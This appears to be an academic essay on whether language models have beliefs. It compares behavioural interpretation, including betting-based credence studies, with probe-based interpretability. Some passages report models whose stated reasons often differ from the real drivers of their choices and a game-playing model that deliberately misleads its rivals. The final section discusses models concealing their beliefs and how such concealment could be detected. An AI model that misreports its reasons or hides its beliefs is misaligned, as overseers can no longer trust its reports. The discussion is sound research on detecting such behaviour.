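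David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the facts about his brain, and asked how we could use them to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this makes Lewis's project compatible with research on a model's internal workings, whereas Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour. Lewis could therefore treat a probe's output as one piece of evidence among many.

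Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief, which he calls superficialism. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) describes it as making belief depend on stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, not on a system's underlying architecture. The woman who believes that the pharmacy shuts at six is disposed to say so if asked, to hurry at half past five, and to be surprised to find the door locked at a quarter to six. She has these dispositions even while thinking about something else.

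On all these views, decodability is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. Suppose a model plans errands, answers questions and writes reminders as if the pharmacy shuts at six, but a different part of the network produces each behaviour and no single state marks the claim as true. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity would count against this model, while Dennett could readily say that it has the belief. Conversely, Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes could recover the colours of background objects that made no difference to a model's answer. An interpretationist would want to see behaviour that depended on those colours before attributing beliefs about them to the model.

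The classic objection to judging belief by behaviour alone comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would talk like a believer but would only be looking up its replies. The objection is strong against a purely behavioural account, but less so against Lewis's, because Lewis's interpreter could inspect the machine. It has little force against actual language models, which do more than look things up. As evidence, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model that learned Othello from lists of moves. A game of Othello can begin with any of four moves, and researchers left games beginning with one of them out of the training data. The model did equally well on those games.

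### Deriving credences from choices

Decision theorists have a mathematical way of reading beliefs from behaviour. In 1926, Frank Ramsey argued that we can measure a person's credences by the bets she is willing to take. If she would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, she thinks rain is more likely. To get a number, we can offer her a bet that gains r points if it rains and loses one point otherwise. If her credence in rain is p, she expects to gain

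pr − (1 − p)

points, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Suppose she accepts the bet when it pays 9 points and refuses it when it pays 4. Her credence must then be between 1/10 and 1/5.

Leonard Savage proved a much more general result, called a representation theorem. If a person's preferences are coherent enough (for example, she never prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea), she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, using some set of probabilities. Decision theorists call these probabilities her beliefs, but the theorem doesn't require anything in her brain to represent them.

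These methods need to restrict what the person might want and believe. In a blog post, Wilder notes that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. If a woman with a headache walks past an open pharmacy, she may think it is shut, think aspirin is poisonous, or enjoy headaches. Wilder concludes that we have to begin with a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances, even though nobody fully meets it. He also thinks a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The prediction has to work by way of beliefs and aims that fit together in the usual way.

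### Is there still too little behaviour to go on?

Herrmann and Levinstein knew all this in 2024 but still recommended looking inside models, for two main reasons. First, language models offered little behaviour to interpret. It was unclear whether they had preferences, they did no long-term planning, and they could affect the world only by producing text. Second, a researcher can see a model's weights and activations, alter them precisely and start every conversation with the model in the same state. People offer more behaviour, and their inner workings are harder to examine and control, so we interpret them from the outside.

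The first reason is weaker than it was. Friedman and Duede describe models that use search engines, write and run code and send emails, and suggest treating the tools a model chooses as part of its behaviour. Behaviour has also become easier to collect. Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models for 16 responses to each of 1,500 cases. A model starts each conversation afresh, so unlike a person it can answer 16 forms of the same question without remembering its earlier answers. Herrmann and Levinstein listed this as an advantage for studying models' internals, but it is at least as useful for studying their behaviour.

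The second reason applies only to people who have the model's weights. One of the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study, GPT-5.6 Terra, is a proprietary OpenAI model. Outside researchers can question such a model but cannot train a probe on its activations.

Herrmann and Levinstein's point about planning still has some force. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions and left other kinds of task to future work. A model that spends hours on a project with tools must act repeatedly on its view of the situation. Those actions would be much richer evidence than a bet, but it is harder to say exactly what behavior to expect from a given belief over so many steps.

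### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist idea directly. They asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, could predict its other responses. They used three kinds of case:

- a patient's profile from an American health survey, where the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease;
- a transcript from Werewolf, a game in which players have hidden roles, where the question was whether a given player was a werewolf;
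- a description of a social science experiment, where the question was which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

For each case, a model gave a numerical probability, two rough judgements of likelihood on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was whether to screen the patient, or its equivalent. The other 12 used Ramsey's kind of reasoning in three wordings. For example, the model might be told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, to treat missing a case as nine times as bad as a needless test, or to accept or decline a bet that would gain nine points or lose one. Someone who only wanted the highest expected score would make the same choice under all three wordings.

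Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case had a hidden credence z between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision j depended on it as follows:

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and each decision has its own α and its own positive β. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when α + β · logit(z) = 0, and β determines how sharply it switches. If the switch comes at z = 0.1 and β is 1, the model says yes 22 per cent of the time when its credence is 0.03 and 79 per cent when it is 0.3. If β is 3, the figures are 2 and 98 per cent. The formula is deliberately restrictive, because with enough freedom one number could encode any behaviour, and calling it a belief would mean nothing.

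They fitted these quantities on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time (guessing would score 50) and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, hardly improved the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked on a wording or subject left out of the fitting.

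The weaker models often needed a higher probability to answer yes to a bet than to an equivalent instruction about thresholds. A person who refuses a favourable bet may still have a view about the odds, since she might just dislike gambling. Smolin and Wilder similarly suggest that even some weaker models have degrees of belief but don't convert them into numbers consistently. In the strongest model they examined closely, these differences between wordings had largely disappeared.

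This is the best behavioural evidence that a description in terms of credences fits some language models, and it doesn't depend on a probe. But the 16 responses are closely related. The instructions always named an event, and most of the responses amount to judging whether its probability is above some level. The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning first, so a model could estimate the probability afresh each time and compare it with the threshold. An interpretationist wouldn't object to this, since people do the same. Still, the evidence shows that the model gives steady answers when asked, and we expect more than that of a belief. The woman's belief about the pharmacy also affects what she does when nobody has mentioned opening hours.

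The results also don't distinguish tracking the truth from tracking something that usually accompanies it. For example, a number that tracked what a typical doctor would say about each patient would predict the same screening decisions. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have ruled out such readings, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

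They also studied whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a single conversation. For 30 cases in each subject, they had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning, and sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two conversations with the same model can end in noticeably different credences, though evidence from one usually still helps to predict responses in the other. A probe applied to a bare sentence reads the model's state before any of this reasoning, so it may disagree with the model's later behaviour because the reasoning has changed the model's credence.

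### Stated reasons and what drives the choice

Interpretationists usually rely heavily on what people say about themselves. Freedman and Toni tested how reliable a model's statements about its own reasons are. In one version, models compared two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose the drug that would most improve a patient's outcome over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions concerned public policies and software.

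From each model's choices on 400 problems, Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for every attribute. They coded the ratings as −1, 0 and 1, took the difference d between the two options on each attribute, and fitted the formula

logit P(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β · d

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence, with β₀ at zero. Drug A is rated high on efficacy and B low, but A is one level worse than B on both safety and adherence. The contributions are +3, −1 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5, so the model should choose A about 82 per cent of the time. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it is the driver of the choice in Freedman and Toni's terms.

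Freedman and Toni tested these formulas on 100 new problems with four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. The formulas predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. The match rate was about the same (61.3 per cent) when they asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The models weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

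Some of the mismatch is harmless, since it isn't clear which attribute "mattered most" when two contribute almost equally. The stated reason differed from the driver 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11 per cent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. But an intervention suggests that the formula was often more accurate than the model's stated reason. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the driver from the prompt changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36 per cent of the time.

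This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that, for the best models, one numerical probability estimate provides over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses together. But Smolin and Wilder asked models how likely something was, while Freedman and Toni asked them why they had made a choice. People, too, are often better at saying what they think than at saying what influenced their choices. The two studies also used different models, and Freedman and Toni's were mostly small.

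Freedman and Toni claim only a weak, local form of "superficial belief", because the priorities they recovered varied somewhat with the prompt and they did not connect these priorities to anything else the models took to be true. They are right to be cautious, because a weight on efficacy is closer to a preference than to a factual belief. The study is therefore more relevant to interpreting a model from its behaviour than to whether it has such beliefs.

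### Behaviour as a guide to the inside

Friedman and Duede object to identifying beliefs by a list of features because other attitudes have the same features. Their main example is acceptance, a term from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so it would satisfy much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list. Belief differs in that it responds to evidence and stays the same when the stakes change, whereas the lawyer's acceptance ends when she leaves the court. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to observe the system in many settings and vary the evidence and the stakes separately.

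They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish change their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming each other, and researchers studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers realised that prey produce signals affecting only a small area after they watched fish hunt. They then applied signals of that kind and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Observing the fish's behaviour had helped them choose the experiment that revealed this internal mechanism.

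The comparison supports the modest conclusion that knowing what a model does across settings helps researchers interpret its activations. Friedman and Duede go further and suggest that we could answer most practical questions about trust and control from behaviour, without deciding whether models have mental states. They also call probes too coarse to separate belief from acceptance, which seems too strong. A single probe result can't separate the two, but a researcher can apply the same probe under different stakes and roles, as Sturgeon and colleagues did when they found that asking a model to play a character barely moved its truth probe.

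Chalmers wants to keep and extend the inner approach. His programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system's workings in terms of its attitudes towards propositions, such as belief, desire and credence. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because a system with "kill" and "humans" active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because the system might believe it, want it or merely be supposing it. The long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's record might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

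He also distinguishes active judgements, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. A truth probe reads activations, so at best it detects a judgement the model makes when processing a sentence.

Chalmers sorts theories of content by whether they appeal to information, meaning what a state correlates with, or to use, meaning what the state does. He observes that probing relies on information, and that use comes in only when researchers check their probes by intervening. Probing therefore depends on known answers, which are easy to get for the squares on an Othello board but not for most of what we want to ask a model. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals. Interpretationist theories lean toward use instead, and Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. He thinks neither kind of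 theory is likely to be complete alone.

Goldstein and Levinstein also separate inner representations from dispositions to act. They argue that language models have robust inner representations because the models meet conditions drawn from five families of theories: their states carry information, affect the output, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a kind of selection. For instance, when researchers edited the Othello model's record of a square, the moves it predicted changed to fit the edited board. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these, especially from games, suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case for stable dispositions in how models respond to uncertain facts. They are weaker evidence about desires,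 because the instructions told the models what to aim for.

### When the two approaches disagree

Interpretationists and researchers who use probes will often agree about what a model believes, even when the model is strange. Jayabahu's Gemma model told rivals the opposite of the truth on every trial. The best explanation is that it knows the secret value and aims to mislead them, and probes trained on both kinds of trial also found the value.

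They would disagree about a model whose behaviour fits a belief when no probe can find a matching state, or whose probe output and behaviour conflict. Suppose a model's responses to one patient imply a credence of 8 per cent in kidney disease, while a probe on its activations gives 25 per cent. Before treating this as a dispute about belief, a researcher would check that both measurements come from the same point in the same conversation, since the credence can change as the model reasons.

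She could then change the state that the probe reads and repeat the behavioural test. If she pushes the state in the direction the probe associates with disease and the model's credence rises from 8 to 25 per cent, its decisions should change only where the instructed threshold lies between those two figures. If the push only made the model more inclined to recommend screening, it could also change decisions where the threshold is above 25 per cent, and might not change the model's estimate.

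| Response | Before the push | After, if the credence rises to 25% | After, if only the inclination to screen rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability estimate | 8% | 25% | 8% |
| Screen if the probability is at least 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screen if at least 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Screen if at least 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Screen if at least 33.3% | No | No | Yes |

This is close to what Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call a severe test, one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. If the responses followed the middle column, the two approaches would have found the same thing. If the responses didn't change, the probe was probably reading information that the model doesn't use here, and the behavioural figure of 8 per cent would better describe what the model believes.

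When a model behaves like a believer in every setting but repeated searches find no single state responsible, the remaining disagreement over whether it has beliefs is partly about words. Chalmers suspects that there are several notions close to "belief" and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal. Attributing beliefs to the model based on its behaviour would be enough to predict what it does, but would be of little help in correcting a mistaken belief without retraining, because there would be no one place to make the change.

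Inner evidence matters most when a model conceals what it believes. A model that believes the pharmacy is shut but pretends to believe it is open could give the same answers as one that really believes it is open. An interpretationist can distinguish the two in principle, because they would act differently if the first model no longer had a reason to pretend. But researchers may not know that reason or be able to remove it convincingly. If a probe read "shut", they would know what to test for, and could design tasks that a model could complete only by acting on the pharmacy's true hours.
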